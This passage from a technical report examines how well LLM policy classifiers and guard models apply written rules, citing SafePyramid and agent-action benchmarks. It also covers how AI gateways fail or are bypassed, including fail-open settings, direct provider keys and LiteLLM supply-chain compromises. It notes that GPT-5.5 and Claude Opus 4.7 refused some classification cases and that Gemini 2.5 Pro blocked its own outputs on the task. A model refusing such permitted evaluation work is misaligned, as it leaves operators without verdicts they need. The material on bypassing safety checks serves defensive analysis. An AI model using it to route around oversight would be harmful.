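Deleting a rule shows whether a classifier depends on it, but real policies also have exceptions and rules that apply only in some circumstances. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of how classifiers handle these. It contains 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each about 13 turns long, in ten areas such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies, one per level of difficulty, and the classifier has to name every rule that the chatbot broke.

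At the first level, the policy has about 16 rules, some of which apply to the conversation while others only concern the same subject. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. In one example, a user under pressure from an editor asks how to use a named person's social media posts. One rule requires the chatbot to make clear that its guidance isn't legal advice. An exception for urgent deadlines lifts that rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until a lawyer has cleared it. The chatbot didn't tell the user this, so it broke the exception instead of the original rule.

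At the third level, the researchers rewrite the policy in an invented framework with its own concepts, so that a classifier can't rely on familiar ideas of harm. These policies have 33 rules on average.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten leading general models and five guards that accept custom policies. Three of the guards can't return a list of broken rules, so the researchers also ran a version of the test that asks about one rule at a time and combines the answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model named exactly the right set of broken rules.

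| Model | Whole policy: single rules | Whole policy: exceptions | Whole policy: invented framework | One rule per call: single rules | One rule per call: exceptions | One rule per call: invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
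| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard 8B | – | – | – | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard 8B | – | – | – | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM 14B | – | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues call GPT-5.5 the best model because it leads on a score that tolerates a small share of errors. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the exact set more often than GPT-5.5 at the first and third levels. Stronger general models have come out since, so the top scores in the table may already understate what the best models can do.

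Guard models are the ones an operator would put in a gateway. When they were given a whole policy, exceptions reduced their scores to almost zero, with gpt-oss-safeguard 120B falling from 38.6% to 2.0%.

The scores also leave out cases that a model declined to judge. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of all cases and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, presumably because the conversations involve topics such as fraud and sexual content. A gateway that uses a general model as its classifier would get no verdict in such cases, which are not a random sample of its traffic.

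### Why an exact match is so hard

A model can be right about nearly every rule and still rarely name the exact set. If it judges each of *K* rules correctly with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, the chance of an exact match is

exact match = *q*ᴷ

GPT-5.5's 54.0% with 16 rules corresponds to a *q* of about 96.2%, and its 35.3% with 29 rules to about 96.4%. By this estimate, it was no worse at judging each rule once exceptions were added, and its score fell because it had more rules to get right. Accuracy per rule fell only in the invented framework, to about 94%. Errors aren't really independent, and some rules are much easier than others, but the drop from 54% to 35% is weaker evidence that exceptions are hard to apply than it seems.

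Errors in the labels also limit the score. Three language models voted on each rule, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with them over 90% of the time. If 2% of the rule labels were wrong, even a perfect judge would match only about 72% of the sets at the first level and 51% at the third. Zhang and colleagues have no human score for comparison.

A gateway usually needs only to block or allow. In these conversations the chatbot breaks about six rules on average, and detecting any one of them is enough to block the conversation. A classifier that missed each broken rule a quarter of the time would miss all six about once in 4,000 conversations, if its misses were independent. An operator would be badly mistaken to read "12.9%" as the share of bad conversations that GPT-5.5 would stop.

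A classifier is right about harmless text only if it flags none of the rules, whether the operator wants the full list of broken rules or a plain yes or no. With twelve rules and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, 11% of harmless responses would be flagged for at least one. Mistaking one broken rule for another doesn't change a block-or-allow decision, but a false alarm on harmless text does, and most of the agency's traffic is harmless. SafePyramid can't measure how often that happens, because its conversations break so many rules that a guard blocking everything would score very well.

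A classifier also needs to identify the right rule when the rules lead to different actions. The agency wants staff to see a message about self-harm and wants the gateway to block a refund promise. A classifier that confused the two would be right to flag the message but would trigger the wrong action.

### The reply: ask about one rule at a time

Supporters of written policies can answer that a classifier doesn't have to be given 29 rules at once, and their best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues. When gpt-oss-safeguard 120B judged one rule per call, its exact matches on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, which is better than GPT-5.5 did with the whole policy. The guard could apply a single rule reasonably well, so most of the difficulty was in combining the rules. This fits Mistral's advice to ask Shieldstral one question per call.

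In that version of the test, however, the researchers had already sorted the policy so that each question came with the relevant exceptions and conditions. An operator has to do this sorting itself. With twelve rules, that might take the agency an afternoon, and it would write the vaccination exception into the question about medical advice instead of a separate paragraph. With hundreds of rules from several departments, the sorting is a much larger job, and someone has to redo part of it after each change.

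Checking each rule in a separate call also increases false alarms, as repeated checks on a stream do, and the classifier has to reread the conversation each time.

On policies with exceptions, DynaGuard never named the exact set of rules, even when given one rule at a time, and FlexGuard did so only 6.2% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that a classifier that accepts a written policy will benefit much from a well-organised one.

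Some mistakes have little to do with how the policy is laid out. Zhang and colleagues examined individual failures and found that models matched keywords without checking who had made a claim or whether the chatbot had denied it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a view the chatbot had only reported as the chatbot's own. A classifier that makes this mistake could block a reply such as "Some websites say you can skip the vaccine, but that's wrong." Models also wrongly applied exceptions because one phrase resembled the condition.

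More reasoning helps where the rules interact. On the softer score, GPT-5.5 did better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 points on the invented frameworks, but the setting made little difference on single rules. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised its average on part of the test from 55.2 to 60.4. This setup is probably too slow for live traffic, but an agency could use it overnight to recheck a sample of the day's verdicts.

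Supporters could also discount the invented frameworks, and that would be mostly fair, because no company writes its policy in fictional terms. But a travel agency does have terms, such as the name of a fare class, whose meaning comes only from its own documents.

### Agents and other formats

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, tested rules about what an agent does on a website. They took 733 recorded sequences of clicks and form entries, wrote about 2,200 rules for them, such as not clicking "Delete" without confirming first, and labelled almost 60,000 rule-sequence pairs. The agent broke the rule in 42.4% of the pairs.

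Llama Guard 4 scored 42.4% accuracy and an F1 of 59.5, the same as a guard that flags everything. Llama Guard 2 scored 57.5% accuracy and an F1 near zero, as a guard that flags nothing would. Both were trained to detect categories of harm, which don't include breaking an instruction by ordering two cakes.

General models did much better, with Google's Gemma 3 12B reaching 89.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 reaching 89.8%. The paper's own model, PolicyGuard-4B, reached 90.1% and took about 23 milliseconds per check. When people relabelled 287 of the pairs, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time, so these scores are probably about as high as the labels allow. Each pair has one short rule, and these results are good evidence for the supporters' reply.

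(One further model never got a score. Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked its own outputs on the task, so the researchers used the older Gemini 1.5 Pro.)

PolicyGuard-4B's errors were mostly missed violations, often where each step was allowed and only the total broke the rule. For example, an agent may book a flight, a hotel and a car that are each reasonably priced but together exceed the customer's budget. Ordinary code that adds up the prices would catch this better than any classifier. When PolicyGuard-4B screened an agent's actions before they ran, the share of tasks the agent finished without breaking a rule rose from 10.2% to 16.3%, a fairly small gain given how well the classifier detected violations in recorded actions.

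Guards also tend to do best on the tests their makers built. *AdaGuard* and *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) each tested other teams' guards on several test sets, and the pattern is clear in their results.

| Guard | On its makers' own test | On another test |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B | 80.1% accuracy (DynaBench) | 64.1% (*AdaGuard*'s agent records) |
| AdaGuard 4B | 89.3% accuracy (agent records) | 71.8% (DynaBench) |
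| PolicyGuard-4B | F1 of 87.6 (web actions) | F1 of 7.1 (ATBench, longer agent records) |

Part of the drop comes from the change of format, since DynaBench consists of conversations and the other sets record actions. To address this problem, Pham and colleagues wrote up each of 1,000 safety cases as a user's prompt, a response, a longer conversation, the record of an agent at work, and the record of several agents working together. They then trained a very small guard to represent all versions of a case alike.

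On three tests in formats it hadn't trained on, the guard's F1 rose by 45 points on average over the model it started from, while its scores on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed. On the web-action test of Wen and colleagues, however, its F1 of 64.8 is only 5.2 points higher than the 59.6 that flagging everything would score.

The result for confidence scores is more useful to an operator. Pham and colleagues group a guard's verdicts by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct, and average the gaps. On ATBench, the average gap was 45 percentage points for PolicyGuard-4B and about 8 for the new guard. With a 45-point gap, a threshold that the agency had tuned on chat messages would be almost meaningless for agent records, even if the classifier and the policy stayed the same.

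### The comparison across providers

None of these studies applies one written policy across several providers and measures whether customers get the same decisions. They all use recorded material, and in SafePyramid a single model, Grok 4.1, wrote every conversation. The studies therefore leave open whether a classifier catches the same share of violations in Claude's prose as in Gemini's. The formula for leaked violations treats recall as a property of the classifier, but recall could also depend on how the answering model writes.

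An operator could test whether a classifier applies the policy it is given. The agency might take 400 prompts from its logs and write another 200 that are borderline under its rules, such as questions about refunds on half-used tickets or vaccines during pregnancy. It would send all 600 to three providers with the same system prompt and keep the 1,800 responses. Two people would label every response against the written policy and note which rule it breaks, if any, without knowing which provider it came from. A third person would settle disagreements. Two classifiers would then judge all the responses under the same policy.

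| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One classifier's recall and false positive rate, provider by provider | Whether the classifier is equally good at reading each model |
| Two classifiers on the same response | What changes when the agency replaces its classifier |
| The final outcome of one prompt at all three providers, refusals included | What a customer notices after a switch |

Simple agreement between the classifiers would be misleading. If each flags 2% of responses at random, they still agree on 96% of them, because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

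κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such classifiers that agree on 98% of responses have a kappa of only about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The hard part of estimating recall is collecting enough violations. With 50 violations from a provider and a true recall of 85%, the estimate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 200 violations. Careful models rarely break a policy on ordinary prompts, so the agency needs prompts close to the limits of its rules.

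Since the labels record which rule each response breaks, the agency can also repeat the test of Li and colleagues with little extra work. It deletes one rule from the policy, reruns both classifiers on the responses that broke only that rule, and counts how many each now passes. If a classifier still flags most of them, rewriting the policy won't change its behaviour much, and the agency needs a different classifier. If the classifier passes them but catches far fewer violations from one provider than from the others, the agency can keep the policy as written and set a lower threshold for that provider.

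## What happens when the gateway fails or is bypassed

The travel agency set its passport rule once, at the gateway, and every application has followed it since. If the gateway stops applying the rule, every application stops following it too, and this is the main objection to putting everything in one place. The classifier may be down, an application may call its provider directly, or an attacker may take over the gateway. (People also disguise forbidden requests so that a classifier passes them, but a classifier has that weakness wherever it runs.)

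### When the classifier doesn't answer

When a gateway gets no verdict on a request, it can fail closed, which means stopping the request, or fail open, which means letting it through unchecked. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers both in a gateway policy that sends texts to Amazon's ApplyGuardrail. According to MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, the gateway waits five seconds for Amazon and then rejects the request with an HTTP 503 error, the standard code for an unavailable service. If an operator switches on "Fail Open", traffic continues unmoderated instead. MuleSoft titles its sample configuration for that mode "High Availability", although only the chatbot stays available when the check fails.

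Suppose a service handles a million requests a month, spread evenly over time, and 1% of them break the policy. If its classifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 44 minutes a month, 1,000 requests arrive while it is down.

| During the outage | Fail closed | Fail open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 990 | 0 |
| Forbidden requests let through | 0 | 10 |

If one request in 100 breaks the policy, failing closed is the better choice when allowing one forbidden request does more harm than refusing 99 harmless ones. If one in 1,000 breaks it, the harm must exceed that of 999 refusals. The length of the outage doesn't change this comparison, because a longer outage increases the numbers of forbidden and harmless requests in proportion.

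The agency would probably fail open for its refund rule. With a recall of 85%, the classifier already misses about 1,500 violations in an ordinary month, so ten more would hardly matter. For passport numbers, the agency would fail closed or, better, match them with a pattern that runs inside the gateway and doesn't depend on Amazon. The provider's native safeguards keep working while the gateway fails open, but they don't cover either rule.

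The figure of ten applies only if people behave as usual. A classifier may well go down at the busiest hour, and anyone who notices that the check is off can send far more than the usual share of forbidden requests.

The time limit matters as much as the choice between failing open and failing closed. If the classifier hangs, MuleSoft's gateway can wait five seconds for the check on the request and another five for the check on the response. A shorter limit reduces that wait, but more checks time out before they return a verdict. In Wang and Li's tests of OpenGuardrails, 95% of checks finished within 275 milliseconds, so a 275-millisecond limit would cut off the other 5%. That is 50,000 requests a month, fifty times as many as the outage affects. MuleSoft doesn't allow a limit below one second.

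MuleSoft's policy also skips streamed responses, whether the operator sets it to fail open or fail closed. An agency that streams its answers would therefore have no check on them in normal operation, even if it chose the stricter setting for outages.

A second classifier helps a great deal if the two fail independently. If each is down 0.1% of the time, both will be down for about one request in a million. But two hosted classifiers in the same data centre may go down together, and the backup has to apply the same policy.

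### When the gateway itself goes down

If the gateway is down, its applications can't reach any provider, so it always fails closed. LiteLLM publishes incident reports on its own software, and several from 2026 describe this:

- In February, a change closed connections that the gateway was still using, and requests to providers failed. The fix came about six days after the change.
- In April, when a customer's database stopped responding, the gateway froze for 30 to 120 seconds. Kubernetes took it for dead and restarted it.
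- In September, one large customer lost its gateways in two waves over three days, with thousands of failed requests.

The September outage came from the gateway's retry feature, which is meant to prevent outages. A provider kept failing, so the gateway kept retrying, and a faulty record of the retries roughly doubled in size each time until the machines ran out of memory. The outage also required an unreachable cache, so LiteLLM rates the incident as medium.

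An operator might keep a spare provider key in each application in case the gateway fails. That keeps the chatbot running during an outage, but it also lets every application bypass the gateway when it is working.

### Traffic that never reaches the gateway

An application with its own OpenAI key can bypass the gateway by calling OpenAI directly. This can happen by accident. For example, a developer at the agency might build a prototype with a personal key, and the prototype might become the tool that summarises hotel reviews without anyone moving it to the gateway. If that tool makes 2% of the agency's million monthly requests, 20,000 requests a month go unchecked, twenty times as many as in the classifier outage, and no error message appears.

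The usual remedy for bypass is to let only the gateway hold provider keys and to give applications virtual ones. The agency then has to revoke the old keys, because a key deleted from the code still works for anyone who has a copy.

An outbound firewall rule can let only the gateway connect to the providers' addresses. Direct calls from any other server then fail, whichever key they use, including one the agency has forgotten. The rule doesn't cover a laptop on hotel wifi, or a supplier's product that calls a model from the supplier's own machines.

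Amazon lets customers enforce a guardrail at the provider's end. Since 18 March 2025, they have been able to add a condition to their AWS access rules that names a particular guardrail, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025). Bedrock then rejects any call to its Invoke and Converse interfaces that doesn't use that guardrail. The condition applies to anyone who holds the credentials, including a thief, unless those credentials also allow changes to the access rules.

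The customer has to put the guardrail condition in every rule that grants access. *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, an automatic audit from the monitoring company Datadog, fails any rule that allows calls to Bedrock models without that condition. The audit also covers rules that allow everything in Bedrock or everything in the account. Administrators often write these broad rules for convenience, and one of them would let an application skip the guardrail.

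The condition covers only Bedrock, so it doesn't restrict the use of the review tool's OpenAI key. Bedrock would presumably also reject model calls from a gateway that checks text separately through ApplyGuardrail, because those calls don't specify a guardrail. An operator with such a gateway could instead allow only the gateway to call Bedrock.

The agency can look for remaining calls that bypass the gateway by comparing each provider's bill with the gateway's token count. If OpenAI charges for noticeably more tokens than the gateway recorded, something is calling OpenAI directly. This check works only for accounts the agency pays for, so it would miss calls made through a developer's personal account.

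### Four LiteLLM cases from 2026

An attacker who takes over a gateway gets the keys to every provider, can read every prompt and response, and can switch off the guardrails. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* adds that a compromised gateway can alter what it passes to the agents behind it.

LiteLLM has the best-documented failures and bypasses, partly because it is popular and partly because it publishes its own post-mortems. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it examines.

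On 24 March attackers published two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Both contained code that stole passwords and keys. In *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, Schaumann (2026) forwarded a notice to a security mailing list advising anyone who had installed and run either version to assume that every credential LiteLLM could access had leaked.

Sources differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but also tells anyone who installed LiteLLM from PyPI with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says roughly 45 minutes, ending at about 11:25. A post on DEV Community, a forum for programmers, says two to three hours.

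LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) resolves most of the disagreement between these estimates. It reports that PyPI quarantined the releases after about 40 minutes and had deleted them by 16:00. The two shorter estimates are close enough to establish when the quarantine began, but the forum's figure matches neither the quarantine nor the deletion. Operators deciding which machines to check should still use the five-hour window, as LiteLLM advises, because a needless check does much less harm than a missed one.

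Sources also disagree about whether the attackers set out to compromise a gateway. HackerNoon argues that they picked LiteLLM because it holds an organisation's model keys. Trend Micro, a security company, concluded that the campaign didn't specifically target AI infrastructure and that LiteLLM was a valuable but incidental victim. The attack route supports Trend Micro's view, because the attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process happened to run.

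In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were not affected because the image pinned its components to specific versions.

**September: exposed gateways.** *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no key. Operators still using the default key have to change it themselves, because software updates won't replace it. The scan covered only public gateways, so it doesn't give a rate for those on companies' internal networks.

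Wiz also found a flaw in LiteLLM's custom guardrail feature, which lets operators run their own checks inside the gateway. Anyone with access could use the flaw to run their own code with full control of the server, and gateways that required no real key gave everyone that access. That the flaw was in the feature that enforces policy is a fair argument against gateways that run customers' code. Another flaw let people bypass the login for tool connections. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists it among the flaws that attackers are using, and Wiz recorded attempts to exploit it on its decoy servers. LiteLLM has released fixes for both flaws.

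On 13 October the security company Check Point described two more flaws. One was a missing permission check, and the other let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so expose provider keys. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) quotes a Check Point researcher as saying that "anyone holding an account" on a vulnerable gateway could take it over. At the agency, that might mean any employee with a key to the complaints tool. Check Point told ITPro, in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, that both flaws belong to well understood classes of error. Neither is specific to AI.

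LiteLLM had fixed the missing permission check in April. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who run the company, gave 1.83.0 as the fixed version in *Security Update*, whereas Check Point gives 1.83.9 as the first version safe from both flaws. An operator who upgraded to 1.83.0 in April and stopped there may still have had the second flaw in October.

(Reports of LiteLLM's reach also need care. Palmer gives almost 100,000 downloads a month and ITPro gives 97 million. The second figure fits the 23 million a week that Help Net Security reports from another firm. Automated systems install the same package over and over, so none of these numbers counts users.)

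On 21 October LiteLLM's own release system published a malicious version. It stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and in the Docker images for just over two and a half hours, so customers whom the official image had protected in March were exposed this time. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the company noticed at the time and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. An attacker used it in October. LiteLLM first said that the attacker then found engineers' access tokens in the logs of its internal gateway, though it has since corrected parts of that account. If that part is right, the attacker got the tokens through central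 logging, one of the main attractions of a gateway.

About four and a half hours later, the thieves were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. Whatever the March attackers intended, these attackers knew that a gateway's keys were valuable. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach from the October release.

After March, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images so that customers could verify where they came from. But in October the company's own system signed the malicious release, so verification would presumably have approved it. PyPI and LiteLLM withdrew all three malicious versions within hours, so operators who waited a few days before installing each release would have avoided them all.

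Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer, and LiteLLM worries that AI agents can now turn a published fix into an attack before users have upgraded. It plans to distribute its most severe fixes privately first. A few days' delay would have made little difference for the flaws Check Point described, though, because LiteLLM had announced one of the fixes six months earlier. Most operators would do well to wait three days for routine releases and make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

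### Do the alternatives fail less?

People who favour the gateway reply that checks in each application or at each provider also fail, and that those failures happen in more places and are harder to notice. There is decent evidence that they happen in more places, at least where keys are concerned.

Applications that hold their own keys can leak them. By early November 2026, Wiz had counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting applications that had reported security incidents since the start of October, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In several of these incidents, the attackers looked for customers' model keys. In one of two thefts that Wiz traced, the thieves tested the key within half an hour, used it lightly for a few days, and then made about 800,000 calls to Bedrock in 30 hours. Together, the two thefts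 cost the victims more than $100,000 at list prices.

*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers similar thefts reported by Google's security researchers, with bills of up to $1 million. In one case the attacker got in through a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway, but most often attackers used a stolen cloud credential. If they had stolen a virtual key instead, the gateway's budget and rate limits would have capped the bill, and its guardrails would have checked every call.

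Dragos, an industrial security firm, has produced the best evidence about providers. Between July and November 2026 it sent about two million prompts through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies that host models. Each prompt contained a unique link or a fake password, so any use of one proved that somebody had read that prompt. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, the earliest breach began in mid-July, and people were still using the planted secrets in November. Some of the prompts had a setting that forbids the host to keep any data.

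OpenRouter says the leaks happened at the hosts, not in its own systems, and it removed three hosts. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine says that nobody has officially named the removed hosts and that these three companies posted their own disclosures. Novita's disclosure is the most relevant to a safety policy because a routing mistake sent some customers' requests to another company from 28 May to 11 November, and those customers were wrong about who was processing their text.

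These leaks lasted months and the malicious LiteLLM releases lasted hours, which seems to support the claim about visibility but makes the gateway look better than it should. The hours count only the time people could download the bad version, not the time attackers spent inside the companies that installed it. LiteLLM's exposed key also stayed valid from May to October. Gateways can fail quietly too. For six days in July, LiteLLM broke a cost-saving feature for some Claude customers, whose requests kept succeeding while their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled.

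The prompt thefts were also failures to keep text private, and masking at the gateway would have limited what the thieves could read.

A rough model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *p* be the yearly chance that an attacker compromises the gateway, *q* the chance for a single application that holds its own key, and *L* the loss if the attacker gets everything. Suppose each of *n* applications holds an equal share of what there is to lose. Then

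expected loss with a gateway = *p* × *L*

expected loss without one = *n* × *q* × (*L* / *n*) = *q* × *L*

The number of applications cancels, so on average the gateway is safer only if *p* is lower than *q*. Even when the two are equal, the pattern of incidents differs. If ten applications each have an independent 2% chance of failing in a year, the agency has an 18% chance of at least one incident, usually a small one. With a gateway at the same 2%, incidents are rarer, but each one affects all ten applications at once.

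Either answer is plausible. One security team can guard one gateway better than ten development teams can guard ten programs. But a gateway attracts more capable attackers because it holds more, and Wiz's scan found 295 open gateways, which suggests that many operators don't guard theirs at all. The equal shares also understate the damage from a compromised application, since one leaked key may give access to the company's whole account with that provider.

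### The data that would decide it

Published incidents can't settle this because the reports almost never include a denominator. Attackers got in through one LiteLLM gateway and many stolen cloud credentials, but those counts are hard to compare without knowing how many companies use each. Wiz's 9.6% does have a denominator, but it measures exposure to attack rather than actual break-ins.

A useful record would list, for each failure, where the check ran, what went wrong, how long it went unnoticed, and how many requests went unchecked or how many keys leaked. It would also need the total number of deployments and requests those failures came from, for companies with and without a gateway. LiteLLM's incident reports come close to providing the details of each failure. They give a date, duration, severity, affected versions and cause, although the report on a March fault that put secret keys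 in guardrail logs lists the duration as "Unknown". Nobody publishes such reports for checks that a company's developers write into an application such as a booking tool, so a count of public incidents will make gateways look worse than they are.

The agency could measure missed checks itself by borrowing the idea of planted prompts from Dragos. Every hour, a program would send a harmless test message that breaks a made-up rule through each of the agency's applications and record whether anything stopped it. A check that is off 0.1% of the time would fail about nine of the 8,760 tests in a year, enough to distinguish it from one that is off 1% of the time. The tests would also find the forgotten review tool on the first day, but only if it was on the list of applications to test.

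Takeovers are too rare for the agency to compile this half of the record alone. At a 2% yearly chance, it would wait about 50 years for its first case, so the data would have to come from many operators reporting to an insurer or a regulator.
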